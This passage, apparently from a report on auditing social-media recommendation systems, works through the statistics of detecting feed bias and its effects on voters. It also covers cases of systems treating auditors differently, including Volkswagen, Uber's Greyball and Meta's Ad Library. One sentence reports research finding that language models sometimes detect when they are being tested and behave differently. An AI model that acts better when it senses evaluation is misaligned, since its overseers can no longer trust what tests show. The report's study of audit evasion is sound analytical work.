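The gap widens as the platform grows. If the platform serves ten times as many exposures and the auditor still collects 10,000, ten times as many altered exposures can go undetected. With the complete record, the number would rise only about threefold. If the auditor always sees a random 1% of exposures, the number also grows at this slower rate, but it is ten times what it would be with the complete record. A fixed number of sock puppets therefore becomes a weaker check on an evenly spread bias as a platform grows. Access to full logs, discussed in a later section, does not have this disadvantage.

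### When the baseline is uncertain

This assumes that the auditor knows the neutral share exactly. Suppose instead that she knows only that it is between 49% and 51%, and she finds that 50.8% of a billion exposures are right-leaning. The standard error is negligible, at less than 0.002 percentage points. But if the neutral share is 50.8%, there is no bias, and if it is 49%, the platform has altered 18 million exposures. With more data she could measure the 50.8% more precisely, but she still couldn't tell which explanation is correct.

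If auditors know the neutral share only to within a margin of m on either side of a central value, they cannot identify a bias that leaves the observed share inside that range, however large their sample. The hidden bias can be as large as m if the true neutral share is in the middle of the range, and as large as 2m if the share is at one end and the bias is towards the other. With a margin of one percentage point, the uncertainty about the baseline matches the sampling uncertainty after about 10,000 exposures. Beyond that, auditors will probably gain more from working to narrow the margin than from collecting more posts.

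Radio engineers call a similar limit the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) wall. *SNR Walls for Signal Detection* (Tandra and Sahai, 2008) describes a signal strength below which a detector is not robust, however long it observes the channel. Its abstract treats small modelling uncertainties as unavoidable in any practical system. Suppose a receiver measures only total power, and its user knows only that the noise power is between 0.9 and 1.1 units. A reading of 1.05 could be pure noise, or noise of 0.95 plus a signal of 0.1, and measuring for longer would not show which.

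Ker found the same problem in his photographs. His detector's average error was only 0.00018 on the photographs in his main experiments, but it was often 0.005 or more on some other kinds, such as colour images that had never been compressed. Combining many estimates then produced many false alarms, because a constant error looks like a little hidden data in every photograph. He suggested either allowing for the largest plausible error, which makes small amounts of hidden data undetectable, or letting the test estimate the error, which still detects data concentrated in some photographs but not data spread evenly across all of them. The problem disappeared if he first calibrated the detector on photographs of the right type.

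An auditor can calibrate similarly with control accounts or by comparing two versions of a system. She then estimates the baseline from data, so its sampling error shrinks as the sample grows. This works for testing whether the platform treats older users differently. It works less well for testing whether a feed favours a party relative to the available content, because no control account shows what a neutral platform would recommend. Ibrahim and colleagues had to model the neutral balance on TikTok instead, so they could not have identified a lean smaller than the disagreement between their models.

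The square root law assumes a well-informed observer, but in an audit the platform usually knows more about the baseline than the auditor does. According to *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010), the law applies when the detector knows the distribution of unaltered objects perfectly and the person hiding data does not. The law is therefore more likely to overstate what an audit can detect than to understate it. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, likewise assume that the warden knows the strength of the noise, and exclude uncertainty that never shrinks. They cite other research in which such uncertainty lets Alice keep transmitting at constant power as n grows.

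### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

Alice has to transmit strongly enough for Bob to decode her message. Steering has no such receiver, since a platform can influence what people see without anyone extracting a message from the feed. Only the detection part of the square root law therefore applies to audits. The platform can make its steering as weak as it likes, and it needs no secret codebook.

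In another respect, steering is easier to detect than a message. Alice can send positive and negative signals equally often, so Willie's readings become slightly more variable but their average stays the same. A platform that favours one side has to move the average. If Willie's error probabilities must again add up to at least 0.9 over a million uses of the channel, Alice's signals can be up to about 1.7% of the standard deviation of the noise, but a constant shift in one direction can be only about 0.02%. The closest equivalent of Alice's message is the bias described in the previous section, which varies unpredictably in direction and cancels out.

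A platform can also escape the limit if the auditor doesn't measure what the platform changes. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) proves the square root law for many channels, including ones with only two possible outputs, which are closest to a count of two types of post. It also describes an exception: if Alice can mix her signals so that the output has the same distribution as when she is silent, the amount she can hide grows in proportion to n. The equivalent for a feed is the earlier example of swapping rival candidates' posts when the auditor counts both as politics. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) also describes some models in which the amount that can be hidden is proportional to n.

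If Alice knew exactly what innocent images look like, she could make hers statistically identical to them, according to *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field. Steering cannot be perfectly hidden in this way from an auditor who knows the baseline and measures the right quantity, because steering by definition shifts exposures.

The calculation for one billion exposures assumed that they were independent, but real exposures are correlated. In the earlier example with 200 exposures per account and an intra-class correlation of 0.05, a million exposures carry about as much information as 91,000 independent ones. With the same correlation, the number of alterations that could go nearly undetected among a billion exposures rises from 100,000 to about 330,000. But correlation doesn't necessarily change the square root growth. Bash and colleagues note that other researchers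 have extended the steganographic law to objects in which neighbouring elements depend on each other.

In the model of Ahmadi and colleagues, Willie first subtracts everything he can predict about other transmissions, and the limit depends on the noise that remains. Some of the noise in a feed is also predictable, and an auditor can similarly remove some of it by comparing each account with its own earlier feed or with a matched control. The square root in the formula stays, but with less noise, less bias can go undetected.

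The evidence also accumulates over time. Wang and colleagues point out that Alice cannot simply reuse her code, because each repetition makes detection more likely. Suppose an auditor samples 10,000 exposures a week from a platform with a constant bias of 0.14 percentage points. Each weekly audit has only about 6% power, but the combined data from 100 weeks have 80% power. Combining the results requires auditors to publish their estimates, because reporting only whether each audit found a significant bias discards most of the evidence. To stay nearly undetectable for 100 weeks instead of one, the platform would have to make its bias ten times weaker.

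The accumulated evidence is useful only if the bias and the baseline stay comparable. X's algorithm may change every few days, and a platform could steer only briefly, for example in the week before an election. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, when Alice transmits in one secret slot out of T, the amount she can hide rises by a factor of about √(log T), ignoring constants. With 52 possible weeks that factor is only 2, so having to search a whole year for one biased week makes detection only somewhat harder, provided the auditor was collecting data in that week.

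## Detecting effects on people

The limits described so far apply to detecting changes in what users see. People worry about steering mostly because it might change what users think or do, which is usually much harder to measure. Someone who sees 100 extra political posts may not change her mind, so the effect on opinions tends to be far smaller than the effect on the feed. Opinions and behaviour also vary for many reasons unrelated to the platform, such as family, income and other news, and this variation is noise. Auditors get far fewer observations of behaviour such as voting, which happens every year or two, than of a feed, which provides 100 observations a day.

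### Advertising

Advertisers have a strong financial reason to solve this problem, and better data than most auditors will get. In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) analysed 25 online experiments with large American retailers and financial firms. Most of the campaigns reached hundreds of thousands or millions of people. The retailers could link the advertisements each person was shown to that person's purchases, including those in physical shops.

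A typical retail campaign cost 14 cents per person. If half of the price of each sale is profit, the campaign has to raise average sales by 35 cents to earn a 25% return. But average sales over the period were $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot. For an average instead of a share, the sample size formula becomes

n = 7.85 × 2 × (standard deviation)² ÷ d²

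With a standard deviation of $75 and a d of $0.35, the advertiser needs about 720,000 people per arm. Lewis and Rao calculate that an experiment with 100,000 per arm would fail to detect this very profitable campaign 74% of the time.

That is only the sample needed to show that the advertisements had any effect. To distinguish a 10% return from no return, the median retail experiment would have needed to be 61 times larger. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide. A company with such an interval may not know whether it lost half its money or made a 50% profit.

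Comparing people who happened to see an advertisement with people who didn't is cheaper than running a randomized experiment, but much less reliable. In one of Lewis and Rao's examples, an advertisement breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. If the company shows it to people who were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than everyone else, that difference is 600 times the effect of the advertisement. The same problem arises when a researcher compares heavy and light users of a feed, since the two groups probably already differed in their politics.

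Votes vary less than purchases because nobody can cast 50 of them. But the effects on votes may be smaller, and researchers can observe votes much less often.

### Search rankings and undecided voters

The best-known claim of a large effect comes from the psychologist Robert Epstein (not the Epstein behind the study of values on X). In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (2015), Epstein and Robertson describe five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants said which of two candidates they preferred, searched for information with a ranking that favoured one candidate, and then stated their preference again. They report that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and by much more in some demographic groups, and that the bias can be masked so that participants show no awareness of it.

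*The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper from the same line of research, explains that these percentages measure the percentage increase in the number of participants who vote for the favoured candidate. If 50 of 100 people support her before the search, a 20% shift means that 60 support her afterwards, a change of 10 percentage points.

In a 2017 replication, *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues used 3,600 participants from 39 countries and found a shift of 39.0%, which would take the favoured candidate from 50 supporters in 100 to about 70. They also tested warnings. According to Mind Matters (2025), an alert about possible bias reduced the shift to 22.1%, and a more detailed alert to 13.8%, or about 57 supporters in 100. Only alternating the results between the candidates removed the effect. Epstein and Robertson (2016),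 in *A Replication of the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, compare this to an equal-time rule and suggest that search companies could adopt it voluntarily or legislators could require it.

A later experiment, in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, repeated the basic design with 208 people, who searched for about four minutes on average and opened about four results. The shift was 44.1%, which would raise support for the favoured candidate from 50% to about 72%, with a 95% interval of roughly 66% to 78%. Participants' impression of that candidate barely changed, but the other candidate's average score fell from 7.1 to 4.4, so the bias worked mainly by making the other candidate look worse.

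#### From the experiment to an election

Epstein draws a much larger conclusion. In an article quoted by Consumer Watchdog, he wrote that Google has the power "to flip upwards of 25 percent of the national elections worldwide". The argument is that many elections are close, and that a search company could reach enough undecided voters to change the result. In its simplest form,

change in margin = share of voters who are undecided and reachable × percentage shift

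If 10% of voters are undecided and reachable, and they start evenly split, a shift of 39% changes the margin by 3.9 points. Epstein gives the same figure as the margin of the 2012 US presidential election.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every undecided voter searches for the candidates, sees a ranking as biased as the one in the experiment, and still holds the new preference on election day. If only half of them search and a quarter of the effect lasts, the margin changes by about 0.5 points, though neither fraction is known. Participants also stated their preferences a few minutes after reading material chosen by the researchers, whereas a real voter hears from friends, television and the other campaign for months. The calculation shows only what a company could do and is not evidence that Google has done it.

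The often-repeated figure of 80% is an even weaker basis. Zweig notes in *Watching the watchers* that Epstein has used it in articles and interviews for "some demographic groups". Among several small groups, the largest estimate is usually exaggerated, for the reasons Gelman and Carlin give.

Epstein has answered some of these objections with further experiments. The Indian experiment took place during the 2014 national election, when participants knew the candidates and were hearing much campaign rhetoric. Critics complain that one search is unlike a campaign, and he replies that real users search many times. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content produces increasingly large shifts. He also argues that a rival campaign can't counteract a bias that only the platform controls.

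These are reasonable replies to the criticism that the effect is fragile. But they don't establish how much of the effect persists outside an experiment, because the repeated exposures also took place in simulations, where there were no opposing influences.

Epstein's claim that awareness may not help is less convincing. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* cites an experiment in which the 8.6% of participants who noticed the bias shifted further than the rest. But those participants weren't a random group. They may have noticed the bias because they read the results more closely, which would also have exposed them to more of it. The experiments with alerts assigned awareness at random, or nearly so, and the effect fell by almost half.

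### A message to 61 million people

The largest field experiment on political behaviour took place on Facebook on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, randomly assigned every adult American who opened the site to one of three groups. About 60 million saw a message encouraging them to vote, with an "I Voted" button and the faces of up to six friends who had clicked it. Another 611,044 saw the message without the faces, and 613,096 saw no message.

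Adding faces to a message shown on a single day raised the share of people who clicked the button from 17.96% to 20.04%. The difference of 2.08 percentage points had a standard error of 0.05, which puts it about 42 standard errors from zero. To measure actual voting, the researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. People who saw the message with faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw nothing, a barely significant difference with a standard error of 0.17 and a 95% interval of about 0.06 to 0.72.

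Part of the reason is that the control group was small. It contained only 1% of users, and the researchers could match only about a tenth of users to voting records, so the comparison depended on roughly 63,000 matched people who saw no message. If the true effect is 0.39 percentage points, an experiment with a standard error of 0.17 points has only about 63% power. Splitting the 6.3 million matched users evenly would have reduced the standard error to about 0.03 points.

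The message without faces had an estimated effect of 0.00 points, which Bond and colleagues say raises doubts about purely informational appeals. The standard error was 0.28, so the interval extends about 0.55 points in each direction and includes an effect of 0.39. Their direct comparison of the two messages is better evidence that the faces helped. It also gave 0.39 points, with a standard error of 0.17.

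Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced 340,000 extra votes, about 60,000 directly and 280,000 through its effect on users' close friends. The interval for the direct effect corresponds to about 9,000 to 110,000 votes. The estimate for friends is more fragile. For each close friend who received the message with faces, a user was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. Chance alone would produce values between −0.181 and 0.174 in 95% of cases. The researchers defined close friends as the fifth of friendships with the most interaction. They call this cut-off arbitrary, but their significant results also began there, which makes the estimate more likely to be exaggerated.

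If messages spread between friends, a comparison of individuals will miss part of the effect. About 98% of users received the message with faces, so most people in the control group had friends who had seen it. Any influence that reached them through those friends raised turnout in both groups, so the difference between the groups doesn't include it.

### A 0.1-point change among 50 million people

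Suppose a platform changes its feed for 50 million users and their turnout rises from 50% to 50.1%, which adds 50,000 voters. If they all favour one candidate, that is enough to decide a close race. Bond and colleagues point out that George Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

An experimenter who can randomly assign users and see whether each of them voted needs

n = 7.85 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.001² ≈ 3.9 million people per arm

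The full experiment therefore involves about 7.9 million people, or nearly one user in six. For comparison, the earlier example needed about 1,100 accounts per arm to detect a 1-point shift in the share of political posts.

Practical problems raise the required sample size. If the experimenter can match only 10.3% of users to voting records, as on Facebook in 2010, she needs about 38 million users per arm, or 76 million in total, but the platform has only 50 million. Using all of them would give a power of only about 62%. And if 15% of the people in each arm use the other arm's feed, the measured effect shrinks by 30% and the required sample doubles.

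If past voting and other individual records explain 40% of the variation in turnout, adjusting for them reduces the required sample by 40%, to about 2.4 million matched people per arm.

Vote choice is harder to study than turnout because the ballot is secret. The experimenter would have to ask people how they voted, and 7.9 million survey answers at $5 each would cost about $39 million. Outsiders usually can't assign users to feeds on this scale. An auditor who suspects this kind of steering therefore has a much better chance of finding the change in the feed than the change in turnout.

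### Feed experiments that measured attitudes

Attitudes are easier to study than votes because a survey can measure them on a scale and measure the same person twice, but the results still conflict.

#### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Guess and colleagues switched users to a chronological feed for three months. The switch changed what users saw but, according to Tech Policy Press, had no statistically significant effect on polarisation, knowledge of the election or political participation, including reported turnout. Other researchers dispute how normal the comparison feed was.

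Two related experiments on Facebook had similar results. One removed reshared posts from the feed. The other cut exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third and had no measurable effect on eight attitudes the researchers had specified in advance. AdNews (2026) reported on another experiment, on Facebook and Instagram, that reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% among more than 15,000 users over three months. It also had no measurable effect on beliefs, trust or polarisation.

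These experiments are good evidence against large effects over three months, but they provide little evidence about very small ones. If 15,000 people are split evenly between two groups and half of them hold some belief, the 95% interval around an estimate of zero is about 1.6 points either way. Among 50 million people, an effect of 1.6 points would mean 800,000 changed minds. Adjusting for participants' earlier answers would narrow the interval, but probably not to a tenth of a point.

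The researchers offered their own explanations. The experiment's three months may have been too short, and political news is a small part of what people see on Facebook. Users with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends who had the algorithmic one. They also moved some of their time to TikTok and YouTube, so the experiment partly tested a change of platform.

#### Hostile posts on X

Piccardi and colleagues published a reranking experiment in *Science* in 2025. For ten days, they moved hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 participants, without removing any. Participants then rated the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). According to Northeastern University's summary, people who saw fewer of these posts became about 2 points warmer on average, and people who saw more became about 2 points cooler.

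A two-point change is small on this scale, but the researchers estimate that it would normally take about three years in the general population (The News Minute, *A few weeks of X’s algorithm can make you more right-wing*).

An experiment with about 600 people per group can reliably detect a small change in their ratings only if it adjusts for most of the differences between people. Suppose two groups of 628 give ratings with a standard deviation of 25 points. The difference between their averages has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a 2-point effect would often go undetected. If each person's earlier rating has a correlation of 0.9 with her later one, adjusting for it reduces the standard error to about 0.6 points, which puts the effect more than three standard errors from zero. This adjustment helps less with voting, because a person's last vote predicts her next one imperfectly and there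 may be only one election to study.

#### X's own algorithm

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the feed as X designed it. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. The final sample was 4,965 people. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could study the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

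Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right, but switching it off had no significant effect on political attitudes, much as on Facebook. The last column of the table is calculated from the intervals.

| Outcome of switching the algorithm on | Effect | 95% interval | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | 0.7 to 8.7 | 5.7 |
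| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | 0.8 to 10.2 | 6.7 |
| Does not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 points | 1.8 to 13.0 | 8.0 |
| Index of all questions on policy and current news | +0.12 standard deviations | 0.04 to 0.21 | 0.12 |

These effects come from the roughly 1,200 people who began on the chronological feed, not from all 4,965. Each of the first three is smaller than its minimum detectable effect, so the true values may well be lower. The index is the best evidence because it combines all the questions, which leaves less room for selecting only those that showed an effect. But if the true effect on the index were 0.06, an experiment like this would produce a significant result only about 29% of the time, and those significant estimates would average nearly double the true effect.

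The effect on the feed was much easier to establish. A browser extension collected the first 100 posts in both feeds from 784 participants at the start and 599 at the end. Conservative posts were 2.9 points more common in the algorithmic feed (p < 0.001).

Switching on and switching off probably did not have equal and opposite effects. If switching off simply reversed the effect of switching on, the index should have fallen by about 0.12, but it rose by 0.017. By a rough calculation, the gap between those figures is about 2.9 standard errors. This comparison is needed because equal and opposite effects could still produce a significant result for switching on and a non-significant one for switching off.

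Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Participants who switched to the algorithmic feed became 3.7 points more likely to follow conservative accounts (interval 0.5 to 7.0). The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was then 9.0 points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched (2.6 to 15.5). Someone who has used the algorithm for years has already followed the accounts it promoted, so she keeps seeing them after she turns it off. This could also explain the Facebook result, since participants there had been using an algorithmic feed before the experiment.

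The explanation is plausible but not proven. People who choose a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm, and adjusting for age, education and similar traits can't fully rule this out. The change in opinion appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

Partisanship and hostility towards the other party did not change in either direction. Piccardi and colleagues did change that hostility in ten days, but they specifically moved hostile posts, whereas X's algorithm changed the whole mix of content. A general measure of polarisation may therefore miss an effect that depends on which posts a platform moves and which opinions a researcher asks about.

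### Effects on what people write

All these experiments compare users who draw on the same supply of posts. In a November 2026 commentary, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson argues that such comparisons miss a second effect. Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn what spreads, and the posts available to everyone gradually change. Ranking could therefore seriously harm the supply of information even if its short-term persuasive effect is weak.

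For example, an experiment that gave some YouTube viewers different recommendations would have measured how often they clicked on the videos with cleavage thumbnails, but not how many such videos uploaders made because of the ranking.

Suppose 8 of every 100 posts on a platform are angry before it introduces engagement ranking. After a few years, writers have adapted to the ranking, and 12 of every 100 posts are angry. The ranking also promotes angry posts, so the algorithmic feed contains 15 per 100, while a chronological feed contains 12. An experiment that compares the two feeds finds an effect of 3 points, although the ranking has added 7. An audit that uses the available content as its baseline also misses the 4 points that came from writers adapting.

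Clementson describes a mechanism but doesn't estimate the size of its effect. Measuring it would require randomly changing the incentives of the people who post. A platform could, for example, change how it ranks everything in some communities but not others, then compare what people write in the two groups a year later. The communities would need to have little contact with each other, since writers copy what works elsewhere. The sample size would then depend mainly on the number of communities, so a platform with 50 million users in 20 separate language communities would have only 20 units to randomise.

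## Systems that treat auditors differently

Every calculation so far depends on the platform treating the auditor's accounts and queries like an ordinary user's. If it doesn't, she is measuring a different system from the one ordinary users see, and collecting more data will make her estimates more precise without removing that bias.

Audit evasion means showing auditors, or anyone who resembles them, something better than ordinary users get. Companies have done this deliberately. Systems also treat auditors differently for reasons unrelated to hiding a bias, and this can look the same as evasion from the outside.

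### Spam filters, new-account rules and rate limits

A spam filter may restrict sock puppets because they behave much like spammers: they are new, they act on a schedule, and many of them may share an internet address. Platforms also tend to show new accounts generally popular content because they have little data about the user, and may withhold some functions until she verifies her identity. Rate limits cap how many requests one address can make in a given time. A scraper that exceeds the cap may get an error message, a shortened list or an old stored copy of the page.

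Some of these effects are easy to notice. TikTok suspended some of the Abu Dhabi group's accounts as bots, and X's verification checks stopped about a quarter of the accounts that Morosini and colleagues planned to use in their audit. The problem is worse when an account keeps working but gets a different feed. Suppose political posts make up 19% of the feed for older users and 15% for younger ones, but the platform gives any account it suspects of being a bot a standard feed with 17%. If the platform suspects all of the auditor's accounts, she will find no difference between the age groups, however many posts she collects. If it suspects three quarters of them, the 4-point gap shrinks to 1 point, and she needs about 16 times as many posts to detect it.

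A filter can also create a difference that ordinary users never experience. If it flags the auditor's accounts in only one of two cities, perhaps because the auditor rented a cheap server there, the platform will appear to favour one city even if it treats ordinary users in both alike.

The company's motive matters a great deal in court but doesn't affect these calculations. Either way, the audit measures how the platform treats suspected bots or known inspectors, and provides little information about how it treats its users. Facebook's emergency changes in late 2020 caused a different problem. They also applied to ordinary users, so the experiment measured a real but atypical feed.

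Auditors can test for innocent causes of different treatment more easily than for deliberate ones, because a spam filter or rate limit usually responds to something they control. They can run some accounts at a tenth of the speed, use older accounts for part of the sample, or spread requests over more addresses. If the results change, the original audit was at least partly measuring the filter or rate limit. If the results stay the same, the auditors have ruled out those triggers, but the system could still be using a list of known auditors.

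A system can treat auditors differently even if nobody programmed it to. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that language models sometimes detected that they were being tested, and that this made them less likely to misbehave covertly.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. The cars met the legal limits in the laboratory but emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard in normal driving, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

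Official testing missed this for seven years. Yacobucci (2015) explains in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that carmakers themselves ran most of the checks on cars already in use, and that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested only a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. Neither programme found a problem. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, made the discovery after seeing reports that European diesels passed their tests but polluted far more on the road. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to find out whether American versions did the same.

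Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on set routes chosen to represent Californian driving. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Two of the three also went through laboratory tests (ICCT, *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*). On the road, one Volkswagen exceeded the nitrogen oxide standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20 (WVU Today, 2015). A BMW diesel met its emissions targets, which made it hard to blame the equipment or argue that no diesel could comply.

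Testing three cars was enough to detect the excess emissions because the excess was so large. If the Volkswagens had emitted only 5% more on the road than in the laboratory, ordinary variation in traffic, weather and driving would have hidden the difference.

The road tests showed that the cars behaved differently outside the laboratory, but not why. Volkswagen first told regulators that a software problem was the cause and that a voluntary recall would fix it. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after the EPA and California investigated further and demanded an explanation. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 American vehicles were involved, and in January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

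### Uber's Greyball

Uber began operating in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without a permit. On 5 December a city official booked four Uber rides in half an hour, and each time the driver cancelled. If drivers normally cancel one booking in ten, the chance of four independent cancellations in a row is 1 in 10,000. According to Willamette Week (2017), the inspectors could tell that Uber was evading them. They learned how only in March 2017, when The New York Times revealed Greyball, a software tool that had shown inspectors "ghost cars" that did not exist.

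The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) states that Uber admitted tagging 17 accounts in Portland, 16 of which belonged to government officials, and denying 29 ride requests between 5 and 19 December 2014. According to the Portland Mercury, 26 of those requests came from a single account. Uber used the same methods in other cities, including Boston and Las Vegas, and in other countries, including France, Australia, China and South Korea.

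Greyball was part of a larger programme for excluding people who Uber thought were misusing its service. After the story appeared, Uber acknowledged using Greyball against officials and stopped doing so, but said it had created the programme to prevent fraud and protect drivers (Fortune, 2017). This may well be true. A company can build a filter for a legitimate purpose and later use it against regulators, and someone whose ride is cancelled cannot tell which purpose the filter served.

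Portland also looked for signs that evasion had continued after Uber received a permit in April 2015. City inspectors had by then audited drivers in two ways. In most of the city they hailed cars through the app, so a company could have recognised them and sent its best drivers. At the airport they walked up to cars waiting in a holding area, without using the app. If a company was sending inspectors better drivers, those hailed by app should have passed more often. The bureau found no marked difference between the two groups in how often drivers failed or what they failed on, and the drivers' ages and lengths of service were also similar.

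This is reasonable evidence against large-scale evasion, though airport drivers may differ from other drivers for innocent reasons, and a small difference could have gone unnoticed. The bureau says that finding no evidence of such tools does not prove that nobody used them. It also contacted 60 regulatory agencies elsewhere, of which 17 replied. Seven of those had suspected a ride-hailing company of using software to block or delay inspectors, and four said they had evidence. Agencies with suspicions may have been more likely to reply.

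### Meta's Ad Library

Meta's Ad Library is a public database where anyone can search the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In 2024 Japanese regulators were using it to look for scams, such as fake investment schemes and false celebrity endorsements. A Reuters investigation of 31 December 2025, based on internal Meta documents, reported that Meta feared Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Interaksyon reprinted the investigation as *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026).

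One document described the regulators' searches as a "simple test" of how well Meta was tackling scams. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent advertisements in the library. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted fraudulent-looking advertisements from the library and Meta's platforms. According to the documents, the aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, staff found fewer than 100 such advertisements in one week, and none in the last four days of that week. A prominent Japanese legislator said that fraudulent advertisements were decreasing. Japan did not impose the verification rule, and Meta later used the tactic in other countries.

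Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that removing scam advertisements from the library was not misleading, because it removes them from Meta's systems altogether. He added that finding fewer scams in the library means fewer on the platform, and that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year.

Stone is right that the deletions protected users, which makes this case different from the other two. Volkswagen's cars polluted as soon as the test ended, while a scam that Meta deleted was gone for everyone. But search results can be used to measure the number of scams on the platform only if they include a representative share of them. Suppose 10,000 scams are running and the regulators' usual searches would find 1,000. If Meta deletes those 1,000, the regulators see a fall of 100%, but the number on the platform falls by only 10%. The fall in user reports is better evidence because it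 does not depend on the regulators' keywords. However, that figure comes from Meta, and because it is worldwide and for a later year, it cannot show what happened in Japan in 2024.

An outsider could not have discovered Meta's aim from the library alone, since a genuine crackdown on scams would also have removed them from the search results. Searching with new keywords would have been a useful check, because a genuine crackdown should have made scams rarer in those results too.

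### When all answers come through one interface

In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove a limit on what an auditor can learn if she gets every answer through an interface the platform controls. Fairwashing means making an unfair system look fair. In their model, the system makes yes-or-no decisions about people in two groups, and the auditor computes the disparate impact, which is the acceptance rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the other group. The system passes if this ratio is at least 80%.

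Suppose an auditor sends a lender 200 invented loan applications, half from men and half from women. The lender's real system would accept 50 men and 12 women, a disparate impact ratio of 24%. If the lender knows that these applications come from an auditor, it can tell her that it accepted 40 women. The reported ratio is then exactly 80%, and the lender passes without changing anything for its real customers.

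The proof generalises this example to any list of questions. If no set of answers would pass the fairness test, every platform fails, fair or unfair, and the test is useless. If some set of answers would pass, an unfair platform can give those answers. The auditor sees only the answers, so she can't distinguish it from a fair platform that gives the same ones. Asking more questions doesn't help because the same argument applies to the longer list.

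The result applies only to manipulations that reach the threshold, since a platform that cheats too little still fails. It also depends on three assumptions:

- The platform knows which questions come from the auditor.
- It knows what she will calculate from the answers.
- She has no other information about what the answers should be.

Relaxing any of these conditions gives the auditor a chance, so the result is less discouraging for audits that use sock puppets than for those that use the dedicated interfaces platforms build for regulators. A platform knows that every query to such an interface comes from a regulator, but it has to work out which of its millions of accounts are sock puppets.

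In the example, the lender has to change 28 of the 88 rejections of women, or about 32%. In general, if μ is the true disparate impact and Y is the acceptance rate of the advantaged group, the fraction of rejections it has to change is

(0.8 − μ) ÷ (1/Y − μ)

A very unfair system therefore needs more false answers than a slightly unfair one, which gives the auditor more to find if she has another source of information. (The paper's own formula for this fraction omits μ, so it can't be right in general.)

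### Comparing with an imperfect second source

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose checking some of the answers against a source that the platform doesn't control or can't easily manipulate. The most practical source is usually what the public sees. For example, an auditor who receives data on posts through a platform's programming interface can look up the same posts on its website. The paper notes that researchers found significant discrepancies between the two at TikTok during the 2024 European elections.

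On real platforms, a single mismatch between the two sources doesn't prove manipulation. Users delete posts, like counts change by the minute, and interfaces have bugs, so even an honest platform will produce some mismatches. The paper argues that one mismatch is enough proof if the sources should always agree, but its more general version allows for honest mismatches by giving the second source an error rate.

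Suppose the platform gives the auditor false answers to 2% of her questions, and the second source is wrong 5% of the time. If the platform were honest, 5% of the comparisons would be mismatches. With evasion, a mismatch occurs in two ways. The platform's answer is false and the second source is right, or the platform's answer is true and the second source is wrong:

0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.068

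The mismatch rate therefore rises from 5% to 6.8%. In 1,000 comparisons, the auditor would expect 68 mismatches instead of 50. Chance alone makes the count vary by about 7 on either side of 50, so she would detect this evasion roughly 80% of the time. She could not tell which of the 68 mismatches were false answers, since about 49 would come from errors in her own source.

The table gives the number of comparisons she needs for other error rates, with a 5% risk of accusing an honest platform.

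| Error rate of the second source | Mismatches if the platform is honest | Mismatches with 2% evasion | Comparisons for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 80 |
| 1% | 1% | 3.0% | 300 |
| 5% | 5% | 6.8% | 1,000 |
| 20% | 20% | 21.2% | 7,000 |

An auditor can thus detect weak evasion even with a poor source, provided she makes enough comparisons and knows the source's error rate accurately. If she knows only that the rate is between 4% and 7%, an honest platform could produce 6.8% mismatches, and no number of comparisons will show whether the platform is evading. An uncertain baseline creates the same obstacle. For each percentage point by which the error rate might exceed her estimate, about 1.1% of the platform's answers can be false without her being able to prove it.

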